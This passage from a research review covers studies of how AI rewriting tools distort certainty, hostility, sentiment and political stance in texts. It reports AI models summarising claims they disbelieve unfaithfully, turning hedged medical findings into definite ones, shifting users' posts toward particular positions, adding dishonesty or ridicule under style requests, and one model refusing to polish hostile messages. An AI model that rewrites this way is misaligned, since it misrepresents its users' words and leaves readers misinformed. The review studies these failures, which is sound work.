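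A model's beliefs may matter more when a claim seems plainly false to it. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with the models' beliefs. Every model was less faithful to the claims it disbelieved, by 4 to 32 percentage points. The gap grew most during direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. One 70-billion-parameter model faithfully summarised 91% of disputed documents on health, science and social bias before that stage and 36% after it.

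Zahraei and colleagues counted softening "confirmed" to "alleges" as a failure, but for that model it rose only from 2.3% to 4.9% of summaries. The model far more often reported the opposite of what the document said. Summaries were mostly faithful when the claims concerned politics or other matters on which models had no firm belief. This fits the weak correlation in the rewriting experiment, since few published findings would plainly contradict a model's beliefs. A model also has no prior belief about what Harlow knew, although it may have one about an accusation against a famous company.

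### Asking models to keep the certainty

Belem and colleagues tested whether instructions could reduce distortion by adding three to their scientific prompts, one after another: preserve the meaning, do not invent anything, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites. With only the first two, the models still inflated certainty more often than they weakened it. Adding the third made inflation and weakening about equally common.

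But the balance came mostly from less inflation. In paraphrases, inflation fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while weakening fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%. Reporting only the average change could suggest that the instruction had solved the problem, although about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their sources in certainty. The researchers suggest having a program compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that change the certainty, but they did not test this.

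### Clinical documents

When a model rewrites a whole document, it can drop or merge claims as well as reword them. Belem and colleagues gave the same five models 500 scientific abstracts and 800 X-ray reports, and had the judge match up the claims before comparing them. The models changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims in abstracts, and made claims more certain 3 to 11 times as often as they made them less certain. In the X-ray reports, they changed only 2 to 5% of the sentences. Human raters have not checked this version of the judge.

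A benchmark that counts only marked expressions of doubt and denial gives much higher figures. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents, including hospital discharge notes, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program found 9,184 medical conditions in them, each with a cue showing how sure the doctor was, and sorted these into five levels:

- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
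- probable ("likely")
- possible ("may represent")
- undetermined ("unclear")
- under investigation ("rule out")

GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each summarised the documents for another clinician and rewrote them in plain language for the patient. Given an ordinary request, they kept only 33 to 55% of the conditions, and 33.6 to 45.6% of those stayed at the original level of certainty. The models dropped the uncertainty cue and stated the condition as a fact in 38 to 45% of cases, and added doubt in only 1 to 2%.

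A longer prompt that forbade turning hedged statements into definite ones raised the share of claims that kept their original level of certainty to, at best, 62.5% in summaries and 47.7% in versions for patients. When Du and colleagues gave Gemini individual sentences and asked it to identify the level of certainty, it was right 78.4% of the time, so the models' failure to keep the cues does not seem to come mainly from misunderstanding them.

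These figures probably exaggerate the problem. About a third of the marked conditions are plain denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia". A rewrite for a patient might say "we did not find pneumonia", which means much the same, but "did not find" is not on the list of cues. If the program looked for the listed cues in the rewrites, it would have counted the pneumonia as a definite diagnosis. Two reviewers with medical backgrounds also judged only 82% of a sample of the original labels correct. Of the conditions that models kept under the ordinary request, 8 to 16% fall into none of the published categories of change.

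Both studies tested Claude Haiku. It changed the certainty of 3.4% of sentences in the X-ray reports but turned 42 to 45% of the conditions it kept in the benchmark into definite statements. Part of the gap probably comes from what the researchers counted, because most sentences in an X-ray report are plain observations that express no uncertainty. The studies also used different documents and tasks. In both, the model strengthened claims more often than it weakened them.

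### Personal narratives

A complaint often describes something that happened to the writer, so it may resemble a personal narrative more than an X-ray report. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives from sources including Reddit posts and oral histories. The three prompts were to improve the text while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and simply to rewrite it.

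The study counted 13 features of style and five of the narrator's stance, but not hedges, so it doesn't show whether the models kept the narrators' doubts. All three models changed style in the same direction. When asked to improve the stories, they reduced contractions by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, and used longer words and a more varied vocabulary. The plain request to rewrite had nearly the same effect. Asking the models to keep the author's voice made the style changes 32% smaller on average.

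Rewrites had fewer causal words such as "because", and asking the models to preserve the voice did little to prevent this. They also had fewer phrases such as "I saw", in which the narrator does or perceives something. In a complaint, "because" may link the firm's conduct to the harm, and "I saw" identifies the writer as a witness. The counts do not show whether the models expressed those links in other ways.

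When GPT-5.4 rewrote a story about a breakup, it kept the uncertainty of one claim but made another more certain. The writer says that the couple parted on "what I think is good terms", and the rewrite kept "what I think". The writer also describes the couple "agreeing that" they had a recurring problem, which the rewrite changed to something "we both knew". Unlike "agreeing", "knew" presupposes that the problem existed, so the rewrite commits the writer more firmly to that claim.

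### Whether the results carry over to accusations

In a scientific paper or a radiology report, a hedge usually shows how strong the evidence is. In an accusation it can do the same, but it can also be polite or legally cautious. Suppose a tenant writes to a landlord, "You may have missed my last two emails", knowing that the landlord opened both. If a tool deletes "may have", the sentence becomes more certain and less polite, but closer to what the tenant believes. A newspaper might print "Harlow may have known" on a lawyer's advice, even though its reporter is convinced that Harlow knew. Deleting that hedge could expose the newspaper to a libel claim.

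The judge would correctly record inflated wording in both cases, but it could not determine whether the writer had lost a courtesy, a legal protection or an honest statement of doubt. An instruction to preserve certainty is similarly limited because it leaves out the reason for the hedge. A model that replaces "may have known" with "apparently knew" might keep roughly the same level of doubt but lose wording the lawyer chose carefully.

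Accusations may also start from a different level of certainty than scientific claims. The Harlow complaint contains no hedges, so a rewrite has more room to weaken it than to strengthen it. In the scientific experiment, most models weakened 20 to 50% of the most confident findings. A tool that edits both kinds of text the same way could therefore strengthen a collection of cautious scientific claims and weaken a collection of blunt complaints.

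Genre conventions could have the same effect. If models inflate findings in news stories because journalists write confidently, they might weaken complaints because business letters are usually tactful. They might also add "allegedly" when a text accuses a named person or firm, as newspapers do. Belem and colleagues did not test accusations, and they list legal text among the areas that still need study.

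## Rewriting experiments: whether hostile and harsh language survives polishing

Models that rewrite scientific and medical claims sometimes make them sound more certain and sometimes less. Most of the evidence suggests that polishing weakens hostile language, although it can also make a writer sound more upset. The most detailed experiment is MEZZO, which Chen and Chen released in November 2026. It measures how well the reader of a polished message can still judge how hostile, rude or distressed its writer was.

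### How MEZZO works

Chen and Chen took 33,841 English messages from seven existing datasets, including tweets, online comments and reactions to news stories. People had already labelled some of the messages for toxicity, politeness, emotion intensity, distress, empathy or irony. Others had labels for topic or sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) and served as controls, because polishing should not change either.

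1. Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters polished the messages, on a plain request to polish them and keep their meaning.
2. Three of the models also carried out three other requests: to fix only the grammar, to sound more professional, and to polish while keeping the writer's exact tone.
3. A translation program put each message into German and back, which changes the wording without trying to improve it.
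4. For each signal, a classifier that had learned from unpolished messages scored the test messages before and after rewriting.
5. Qwen3-14B, acting as a model judge, also rated both versions, with no training for the task.

The main measure is retention, the rank correlation after polishing divided by the rank correlation before it. Both correlations are with human ratings of the original messages, since nobody rated the polished versions. Chen and Chen used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 − 6S / (n³ − n), where n is the number of messages and S is the sum of squared differences between the two rankings. Suppose people and a classifier rank five invented messages from mildest (1) to most hostile (5).

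| Message | Human rank | Classifier's rank, original | Classifier's rank, polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

For the originals, the classifier misplaces D and E by one place each, so S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. After polishing, it misplaces C and D by one place and E by two, so S is 6 and the correlation is 0.7. Retention is 0.7 / 0.9, or 78%. Most of the loss comes from E, the most hostile message, which now looks only moderately hostile.

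### How much of each signal survives

These are the results for the plain polishing request, in percent. A figure above 100 means the classifier ranked the polished messages slightly better than the originals.

| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 10 | 13 | 25 | 36 | 21 |
| Toxicity retained | 94 | 90 | 76 | 42 | 92 |
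| Politeness retained | 97 | 95 | 90 | 67 | 89 |
| Distress retained | 101 | 98 | 98 | 86 | 98 |
| Emotion intensity retained | 98 | 99 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Empathy retained | 105 | 107 | 108 | 95 | 100 |
| Irony retained | 101 | 101 | 100 | 101 | 97 |
| Sentiment retained | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Topic retained | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 98 |

Llama lost more than half of the toxicity signal and a third of the politeness signal, while Qwen3-14B preserved nearly all of both.

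Back-translation helps show whether these losses come from rewording in general. The fairest comparison is with Qwen2.5-7B, which changed about as many words. Qwen kept 76% of the toxicity signal and back-translation kept 92%, so trying to improve a message seems to weaken the signal more than rewording alone does. For politeness, Qwen kept 90% and back-translation kept 89%. Only Llama clearly lost more politeness than back-translation did.

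Llama kept much less of the information about hostility than readers might infer from its 42%. The human ratings explained about two-thirds of the variation in the classifier's scores for the original comments, but only about an eighth for Llama's polished versions. Llama removed about 95% of the variation that tracked hostility and 11% of the rest.

That breakdown matters because a loss of variety can be harmless. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 880,000 texts, found that rewriting by language models kept the core content but cut the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50%. If the lost variety had only been noise, readers would understand the writers better without it. But Llama's rewrites kept most of the noise in toxicity and removed the signal.

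Chen and Chen also estimated how much retention falls as a rewrite changes more of a message's words, using fourteen combinations of model and request, with back-translation counted as one. For every 10% of words changed, retention fell by 9.7 percentage points for toxicity, 7.8 for politeness, 2.5 for emotion intensity and 2.1 for distress. It fell by less than one point each for sentiment, topic, irony and empathy.

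Multiplying these rates by the first row of the table gives the wrong answer. At 9.7 points for every 10% of words changed, Llama's edits, which changed 36% of the words, should have lowered toxicity by about 35 points, but they lowered it by 58. The 36% is an average over all kinds of message, whereas the toxicity rate uses only the edits to the toxicity comments, which Llama presumably rewrote more heavily.

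### Where on the scale the loss falls

Retention doesn't show whether polishing affects mild and hostile messages alike. Chen and Chen therefore grouped the messages by human rating, from lowest to highest, and compared each group's average classifier score before polishing (g) with its average score afterwards (h). They fitted a line with one bend in it:

> h ≈ a + b₁ × min(g − t, 0) + b₂ × max(g − t, 0)

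The bend is at t, where the polished score is a. The slope is b₁ below the bend and b₂ above it. Polishing preserves the differences between groups where the slope is 1 and erases them where it is 0.

For Llama, the slope for toxicity was 0.59 below the bend and 0.06 above it. Two groups of hostile comments that scored one point apart before polishing would score only 0.06 apart afterwards. Toxicity scores fell by 1.88 standard deviations for the most toxic fifth of comments and by 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a comment with no hostility can't become less hostile. But the slope of 0.06 means that, after polishing, the classifier could hardly distinguish hostile comments from very hostile ones.

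Polishing can make a more hostile message score lower than a milder one. The "drunk moron" comment scored 0.01 after polishing, while a comment that people had rated only mildly toxic fell from 0.33 to 0.04.

Rudeness followed the same pattern, but less strongly. Politeness rose by 0.70 standard deviations in the rudest fifth of requests and by 0.22 in the most polite fifth. Llama's polishing also raised distress, however, by 0.61 standard deviations in the calmest messages and by 0.27 in the most distressed. Chen and Chen connect this rise to the emotional vocabulary that Abdulhai and colleagues found models adding to essays. A polished complaint could therefore sound less angry at the firm and more upset about what happened.

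With Qwen3-14B, no average moved by more than 0.19 standard deviations.

### Correctable shifts and lost information

The classifiers had learned from unpolished text, so their errors could have two causes. Polishing could have made every comment milder by the same amount, say two points, in which case a reader who knew this could add the points back. It could also have turned mild and vicious comments into the same sentence, leaving readers no way to tell the writers apart.

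To separate these, Chen and Chen trained new classifiers on polished messages paired with the human ratings of the originals. For toxicity, the first classifier's correlation with the ratings was 0.830 on original text and 0.345 on Llama's polished text. The retrained classifier reached 0.533 on the polished text, recovering 39% of the drop. Retraining recovered 54% of the drop for politeness and none of the smaller drops for emotion intensity and distress.

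Chen and Chen call the unrecovered part a collapse, which no reader can undo, but their test shows only what one kind of classifier failed to learn from at most 4,000 messages in a single training run. A stronger classifier might recover more, so the remaining 61% is better treated as an upper limit on the information lost. Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to lost information. The retrained irony classifier did better on Llama's text (0.852) than the original classifier did on original text (0.805), although polishing is unlikely to have added irony. Still, the toxicity classifier's remaining shortfall of about 0.30 is much too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

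A new prompt for the model judge, which required no retraining, explained that an AI tool had polished each message and asked what the original writer had felt. The judge's correlation with the toxicity ratings rose only from 0.19 to 0.21, compared with 0.52 on the unpolished comments.

### What the models delete and what they refuse

Much of the loss comes from removing things that style guides discourage. Llama removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that contained it, profanity from 82%, exclamation marks from 71%, intensifiers from 65%, and stretched-out words such as "sooo" from 55%. It removed first-person pronouns from only 5%. Qwen3-14B removed far less, cutting profanity from 26% and exclamation marks from 8%. In the original comments, profanity alone had a rank correlation of 0.46 with human toxicity ratings, so removing it deprives a classifier of a lot of information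 about toxicity.

Most of these deletions change tone, but deleting an intensifier such as "very" can also make a claim less severe.

Llama also declined to polish 7.5% of the toxicity comments, almost all of them near the hostile end of the scale. The Qwen models refused at most 0.1% of any set. Chen and Chen excluded refused messages from their retention figures. Counting each refusal as the delivered text would lower Llama's toxicity figure from 42% to 31%. A writer whose message is refused can still send the original, with all of its hostility, so Chen and Chen go too far when they describe these writers as silenced.

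### What changes with the request

The wording of the request matters about as much as the choice of model.

| Request | Qwen3-14B: words changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity retained | Llama: words changed | Llama: toxicity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix only the grammar | 3% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| Polish, keeping exact tone | 2% | 100% | 37% | 64% |
| Polish | 10% | 94% | 36% | 42% |
| Sound more professional | 29% | 60% | 63% | 28% |

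Even Qwen3-14B lost 40% of the toxicity signal when asked to make the text sound more professional. Someone who makes that request may want the hostility removed, so not all of this loss is an error. The grammar request did far less damage than the grammar edits to student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied. It was also stricter, allowing no other changes, and did not include an expert's comments on the draft.

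The request to keep the tone named the very things that MEZZO measures, including how angry, polite, sarcastic or distressed the writer sounded. Qwen3-14B responded by hardly editing at all, changing fewer words than when it corrected only the grammar. Chen and Chen conclude that such a request works by preventing edits. Llama's results suggest that it can do a little more than that. Llama changed about as many words as before but kept 64% of the toxicity signal instead of 42%, so it probably chose different words to change. (It also refused fewer comments, which means that the two figures don't cover exactly the same ones.)

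### Sorting messages by hostility

Moderators who read the most hostile comments first need an accurate ranking. Chen and Chen simulated a classifier that ranks writers by toxicity, and varied how many of them had polished their messages with Llama. They scored each ranking with NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect order and penalizes mistakes near the top most heavily. The score was 0.89 when nobody polished, 0.85 when half did and 0.68 when everybody did.

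Although the drop at the halfway point is small, the results differ greatly between writers who polished their text and those who did not. Among the most hostile tenth of writers, the classifier put 73% of those who had not polished into its own top tenth, but only 6% of those who had. A moderator could not see this difference from an overall accuracy score.

Moving down such a list might suit a writer who insults people, but it would harm one who needs help. But the simulation used the model that removed the most hostility, so the effect would presumably be far smaller with Qwen3-14B.

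### From hostility to accusation

None of MEZZO's six signals measures accusatory force, which doesn't depend on how abusive a text is. Toxicity retention would be very low for a tool that made abusive complaints calm but kept every charge, and it could be close to 100% for a tool that deleted the charges but kept the abuse.

The sentiment and topic controls do not fill this gap. The agentless Harlow rewrite is still negative and still about a heater, so a rewrite could score perfectly on both controls and still lose the seller, the seller's knowledge and the killing.

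MEZZO gives some reason to suspect that the two kinds of loss go together, because insulting words often serve another purpose in the sentence. When Llama removed "drunk moron", it removed the culprit as well as the insult, although "someone who has been drinking" would have kept the person. A single example can't show how often this happens, and Chen and Chen did not count it.

The scoring models are another limitation. People may notice hostility that a classifier misses, particularly if they know the writer or can see the rest of the conversation. This matters less for automated moderation, where a classifier often screens text before a person reads it.

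The polishing models are also small and open, unlike the systems behind most commercial products. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Qwen3-8B is as big as Llama-3.1-8B but kept 90% of the toxicity signal. How a model was trained probably matters more. The results show that a polishing model can remove most signs of hostility, but not that current products do.

### Emotional tone in tweets and reviews

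In a *PNAS Nexus* paper, Yifei Wang, Ashkan Eshghi, Yi Ding and Ram Gopal of Warwick Business School reported a milder effect in a much larger set of messages. They used 50,000 tweets about climate change from 2019 to 2021, before AI writing tools were common. According to Maddox's *When AI Polishes Our Words, Does It Polish Away Our Feelings?* (2026), they had a language model paraphrase each tweet within Twitter's character limit, then compared the sentiment of the two versions.

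Paraphrasing moved both strongly positive and strongly negative tweets toward neutral. The negative tweets moved further, so the paraphrases were slightly more positive on average. This happened even when the model was asked to preserve the sentiment or to correct the grammar. The same pattern appeared with a more advanced model and with product reviews. Reviews are the closest thing to complaints in this study, and a bad review that becomes lukewarm has probably lost some severity.

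Part of such an effect can be a statistical artefact. The tweets with the most extreme sentiment scores are often those the program has mistakenly scored as too extreme, so a faithful paraphrase would tend to score closer to the average. But that wouldn't reduce the spread of scores across the whole collection, and Warwick Business School's *How generative AI distorts human sentiment*, which describes an earlier version of the work, reports that the spread did shrink.

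The earlier version used GPT-4 to paraphrase the tweets and VADER to score them. VADER looks up each word's sentiment in a list and adjusts the total for features such as capital letters and exclamation marks. Some of the measured drop in emotion may therefore have come from removing those features. That would help explain why the grammar request failed, since correcting "GREAT!!!" to "Great." lowers the score without changing the opinion.

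These findings appear to conflict with MEZZO, in which sentiment survived almost perfectly. The studies' different measurements probably explain this. Chen and Chen sorted messages into positive, negative and neutral, so a furious tweet that became mildly critical would still count as negative. The Warwick researchers used a graded score, which would show the change.

They also repeated an earlier study of how the COVID-19 pandemic affected sentiment in climate tweets, replacing the original tweets with paraphrases. According to Maddox, several relationships kept their direction, but some weakened and the statistical significance of certain factors changed.

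The Warwick researchers are more optimistic than Chen and Chen about correcting the distortion. ScienceBlog's *AI Writing Tools Quietly Neutralize Human Emotions* reports that they trained models to estimate the original sentiment from the paraphrase, with good results, and had some success training a language model to paraphrase with more natural sentiment. Both sets of results can be right. If paraphrasing shrinks every score by a similar proportion, a model can learn to reverse the shrinkage, but that would not work for the hostile comments that Llama had made almost identical.

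### When the request is for neutral wording

Sometimes an editor's task is to soften a text. Under Wikipedia's policy on a neutral point of view, editors should prefer nonjudgemental language and should state neither opinions as facts nor facts as opinions. In an article about the invented Harlow case, an editor should delete "Disgraceful!". But if a court had established beyond serious dispute that the firm knew of the fault, changing "knew" to "allegedly knew" would break the policy. A good neutral rewrite therefore removes the author's verdict without weakening well-supported facts.

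In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on real Wikipedia passages from before and after editors had revised them for neutrality. They first asked three models, all from early 2024 or before, to say which passages were biased. The best combination of model and prompt was right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When given no examples, ChatGPT 3.5 called 83% of the passages biased, although only half were. Mistral-Medium instead labeled too many biased passages as neutral. An editing tool that saw bias too often, as ChatGPT 3.5 did, would soften sentences that had nothing wrong with them.

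GPT-4 then rewrote the biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed. Despite instructions to make minimal edits, it also made many changes that the editors had not, including corrections to grammar and style. GPT-4 added more words than it deleted, while the editors deleted more than they added.

The 79% figure is weak evidence of whether the facts survived. Suppose a human editor deletes only "disgraceful" from "Harlow's disgraceful sale killed two tenants". A model might rewrite the same sentence as "Harlow's sale, which has drawn criticism, was followed by the deaths of two tenants." This version would score 100% because it removes every word the editor removed, even though it also removes the claim that the sale caused the deaths.

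Ashkinaze and colleagues then showed both kinds of rewrite to paid online raters without saying which was which. The raters judged GPT-4's version more neutral 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. They may sometimes have been right, since the researchers thought GPT-4 had occasionally applied the policy more thoroughly than the editors. But the extra polish may also have influenced the raters, who were not experts in the policy. In earlier work by Recasens and colleagues, people asked to find the biased word in a Wikipedia sentence found it only 37% of the time.

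The preference matters beyond Wikipedia because developers train models on human choices between answers. If people generally prefer the smoother rewrite when asked which is more neutral, this training will reward over-editing. Raters who never compare the rewrite with the source text cannot penalise it for dropping an accusation.

### Styles that bring unrequested changes

Asking for a particular style can also make a text harsher. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) tested two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, for style words that affect their writing in ways people don't expect.

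For each style word, the researchers calculated how the model's internal representation of a plain prompt would have to change to make the styled text more likely. If the changes for two style words point in nearly the same direction, the words are near-synonyms to the model. The researchers then asked people whether a request for one quality also producing the other would be expected, unexpected or neither. A pair predicts a side effect if it is similar in the model but people call it unexpected. Finally, the researchers generated text with and without the style word and used a judge to compare the results.

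Llama 3's "humorous" edits of its own text were more demeaning than the unedited text every time. Articles it wrote to be "enthusiastic" were more dishonest than its plain articles 97% of the time. Mistral's "witty" edits were more harassing.

These are the most striking cases from a search designed to find failures, so they don't show how often style requests go wrong. Of all the pairs the method predicted for Llama 3's articles, 23% held up in more than 90% of tests, compared with none of the pairs chosen without looking inside the model. The comparisons are also relative, so an article can be more dishonest than a plain one while containing only a little exaggeration.

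The direction of the side effects still matters, because an edit for humour could add ridicule to a complaint that had none, and an edit for enthusiasm could overstate what the writer knows. The writer may not notice either change if the text now has the requested style. Jones and colleagues warn that a model used as a judge might also accept a dishonest text as an enthusiastic one.

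## Rewriting experiments: whether models keep an author's position

In several experiments, models shifted a text's stance when they rewrote it, and the direction of the shift depended on the topic. People who ask for a livelier or tidier text usually expect it to argue for the same side. Stance should also be easier for a model to keep than certainty or hostility, because it is coarser.

### Scoring posts before and after editing

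In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had eight open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rewrite human texts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to improve tweets on six topics, such as feminism and atheism, and to turn one-sentence arguments into posts on eight, such as gun control and the death penalty, with abortion in both sets. The models had standing instructions to keep the user's "voice and meaning". They rewrote each text five times for each of three differently worded requests.

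The researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) with five classifiers, each built on a different text embedding model. For each topic, each classifier computed one average embedding for the human texts labelled in favour and another for those labelled against. It then scored a new text by which average the text was closer to. The final score combined all five, giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers. On human tweets, it identified the correct side 87% of the time, ranging from 82% for feminism to 92% for climate change.

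The shift is the rewrite's score minus the source text's score. Fifteen rewrites of one tweet are not independent evidence, so the researchers estimated the average shift with a mixed-effects model. This allows each tweet and each wording of the request to have its own typical shift, so that a few unusual tweets are not mistaken for a general trend. The main analysis used only tweets that the classifiers had placed on the correct side. It also left out rewrites that crossed the midpoint, because a user would probably not post them.

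Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, moved tweets towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models did much the same. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the same team, lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that models favoured. The models pushed against atheism and the death penalty.

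Rewrites that crossed the midpoint are easier to interpret than small changes in score. The table gives the percentage of rewrites that the classifiers placed on the opposite side of the midpoint from the source text.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for to against | Gemma 3 12B: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
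| Climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer texts than Gemma, and on atheism its few reversals mostly went in the opposite direction from Gemma's. Some reversals are obvious. Llama-3.1-8B turned a tweet tagged "#AbortionIsMurder" into one tagged "#ProChoice". Another tweet sarcastically called cracking summer ice "SO ALARMING" and had a climate-hoax tag. A different model rewrote it to express sincere alarm and tagged it "#ClimateAction".

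### The models' own opinions

A natural explanation is that models edit text towards the opinions they generate when writing on their own. To test this, Tsirtsis and colleagues had models complete sentences such as "Regarding feminism, I believe that" and scored the completions with the same classifiers. Across models and topics, the correlation between the opinion in the completion and the average shift was 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation.

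Atheism is the clearest exception. The models' own statements were favourable to it, but their edits tended to move tweets against it, so predicting the edits from the models' stated opinions would have given the wrong direction. The correlation may also be somewhat too high. If the classifiers tend to score any model-written text on a given topic as favourable, they would raise both the measured opinion and the measured shift.

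### Pull and direction

An average shift mixes up two things a tool can do to a position. It can make every text more moderate, and it can favour one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues use a simple formula in their theoretical work that separates them:

> y = m × x + (1 − m) × v

Here x is the score of the source text and y is the score of the rewrite. The neutral point, v, is the one score that the tool doesn't change. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the share of a text's distance from v that remains after the rewrite. If m is 0.8, every text moves a fifth of the way towards v.

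Suppose three people post about gun control, one strongly against it (0.1), one undecided (0.5) and one strongly in favour (0.9). These are the scores after editing by two invented tools, both with m at 0.8.

| Source text | Rewrite, v = 0.5 | Rewrite, v = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Average: 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Both tools shrink the gap between the strongest opponent and the strongest supporter from 0.80 to 0.64, because the gap depends only on m. With v at 0.5, the average does not move, so a study that reported only the average shift would miss the weakening on both sides. With v at 0.7, the average rises by 0.04. Both strong opinions still become milder, but the opponent moves 0.12 toward the middle and the supporter only 0.04. A mild supporter at 0.6 would become slightly stronger, at 0.62.

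Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that m is below 1, which keeps the scores between 0 and 1 and the mathematics manageable, but they did not infer this limit from the data. The formula therefore cannot describe a tool that makes both sides more extreme, which would need m above 1. Some of their real examples don't look like moderation. One tweet sympathetic to feminism, for instance, went from 0.70 to 0.97. For their simulations, they fitted flexible curves to the actual scores.

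Those simulations concern what happens when people read each other's edited posts. In the model, each person's opinion is repeatedly updated to a mix of their initial opinion, with weight λ, and the edited opinions of the people they follow. If everyone uses the tool, is equally stubborn and belongs to a network with balanced influence, the average opinion finally shifts by the tool's one-off effect multiplied by

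> (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

When λ is 0.3 and m is 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6, so the 0.04 shift in the example becomes about 0.06. In simulations of posts about abortion on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users editing through Gemma, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. This result comes from the model of influence, and nobody has yet measured such growth among real users.

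The neutral point may depend on a tool's instructions as well as its language model. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, which asks xAI's model Grok for background to a post. Grok's background claims supported the author's side 24 percentage points more often for posts against abortion than for posts defending it. Removing one guideline, which invited Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", reduced the gap by 20 points. Explaining a post differs from editing it, but editing tools also run on instructions that users don't normally see.

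### Whether the score measures strength of opinion

Like the sentiment scores used on euphemisms, this score measures confidence in a label, not how strongly the text expresses a position. The researchers tuned it so that roughly nine in ten texts scoring 0.9 should be in favour. "On balance I support gun control" is mild but clear, so it should score near 1, while a furious and sarcastic defence of gun control might score near the middle.

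The tweet about feminism whose score rose from 0.70 to 0.97 said ironically that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". In the rewrite, the author is proud to stand up for equality. The opinion is easier to recognise, but it is hard to say whether it is stronger. Another author joked about being asked so often about becoming a vicar that it might actually happen. That tweet scored 0.23 on atheism, and its rewrite, in which the author asks readers to "send prayers", scored 0.06. Neither version takes a position on whether God exists.

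Making opinions clearer would move supporters' posts towards 1 and opponents' towards 0, so it would not explain a shift in a common direction, but a change in tone might. Models asked to improve a post often make it more upbeat, and people probably write more cheerfully about causes they support than about causes they oppose. A cheerful rewrite could therefore resemble the "in favour" tweets even if it kept the author's view. This would also account for the atheism result, because many of the uplifting tweets on that topic are religious. One of the three requests was for a "more engaging" post, which invites this kind of change.

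A check by Tsirtsis and colleagues is partial evidence against that explanation. They told Gemma that it held views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and the shifts changed as expected. For instance, the shift in favour of abortion shrank and then reversed as the stated views became more conservative. So the score does respond to political content. But the check doesn't establish that a cheerful but faithful rewrite would have a shift of zero. Testing that would require scoring rewrites that people had confirmed as faithful. The researchers recommend adding human participants.

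### How strong the opinions seem to readers

In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then produced another version from the writer's paragraph, from bullet points or from just a rating of agreement. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved.

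With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions on a 100-point scale, 7.8 points more confident, and 3.7 points less angry. Measuring only anger would therefore have suggested that AI help made their opinions seem less extreme.

Confidence rose by about 18 points for writers whose own paragraphs seemed unconfident, but by less than 3 for those who already seemed confident. This pattern resembles the formula's pull towards a neutral point, with v set high. Some of the difference is probably the same statistical artefact as in the Warwick study of tweets.

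Much of the effect came from conditions in which the model received little input. Averaged over 20 rating scales, the two versions differed by 10.5 points when the model saw only a rating. They differed less in the two conditions closest to polishing, by 6.0 points when the model improved a full paragraph and by 4.8 when it rewrote one.

In a follow-up that used bullet points, a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, which was not statistically significant. Using a program trained on readers' ratings to choose among several candidate paragraphs reduced the increase to 3.4 points, but writers then preferred the AI version to their own only 49% of the time, down from 59%. The program had also removed some of the added confidence and clarity that writers liked.

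### Essays revised by students and by models

The essay experiment of Abdulhai and colleagues has something that the tweet experiment lacks: revisions by the original authors. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students each wrote an essay for or against self-driving cars, received an expert's comments, and revised the essay. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with and without the comments. The five requests were:

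- a general revision
- a "minimal" revision
- a revision for grammar
- the completion of an essay from its supposed first paragraph
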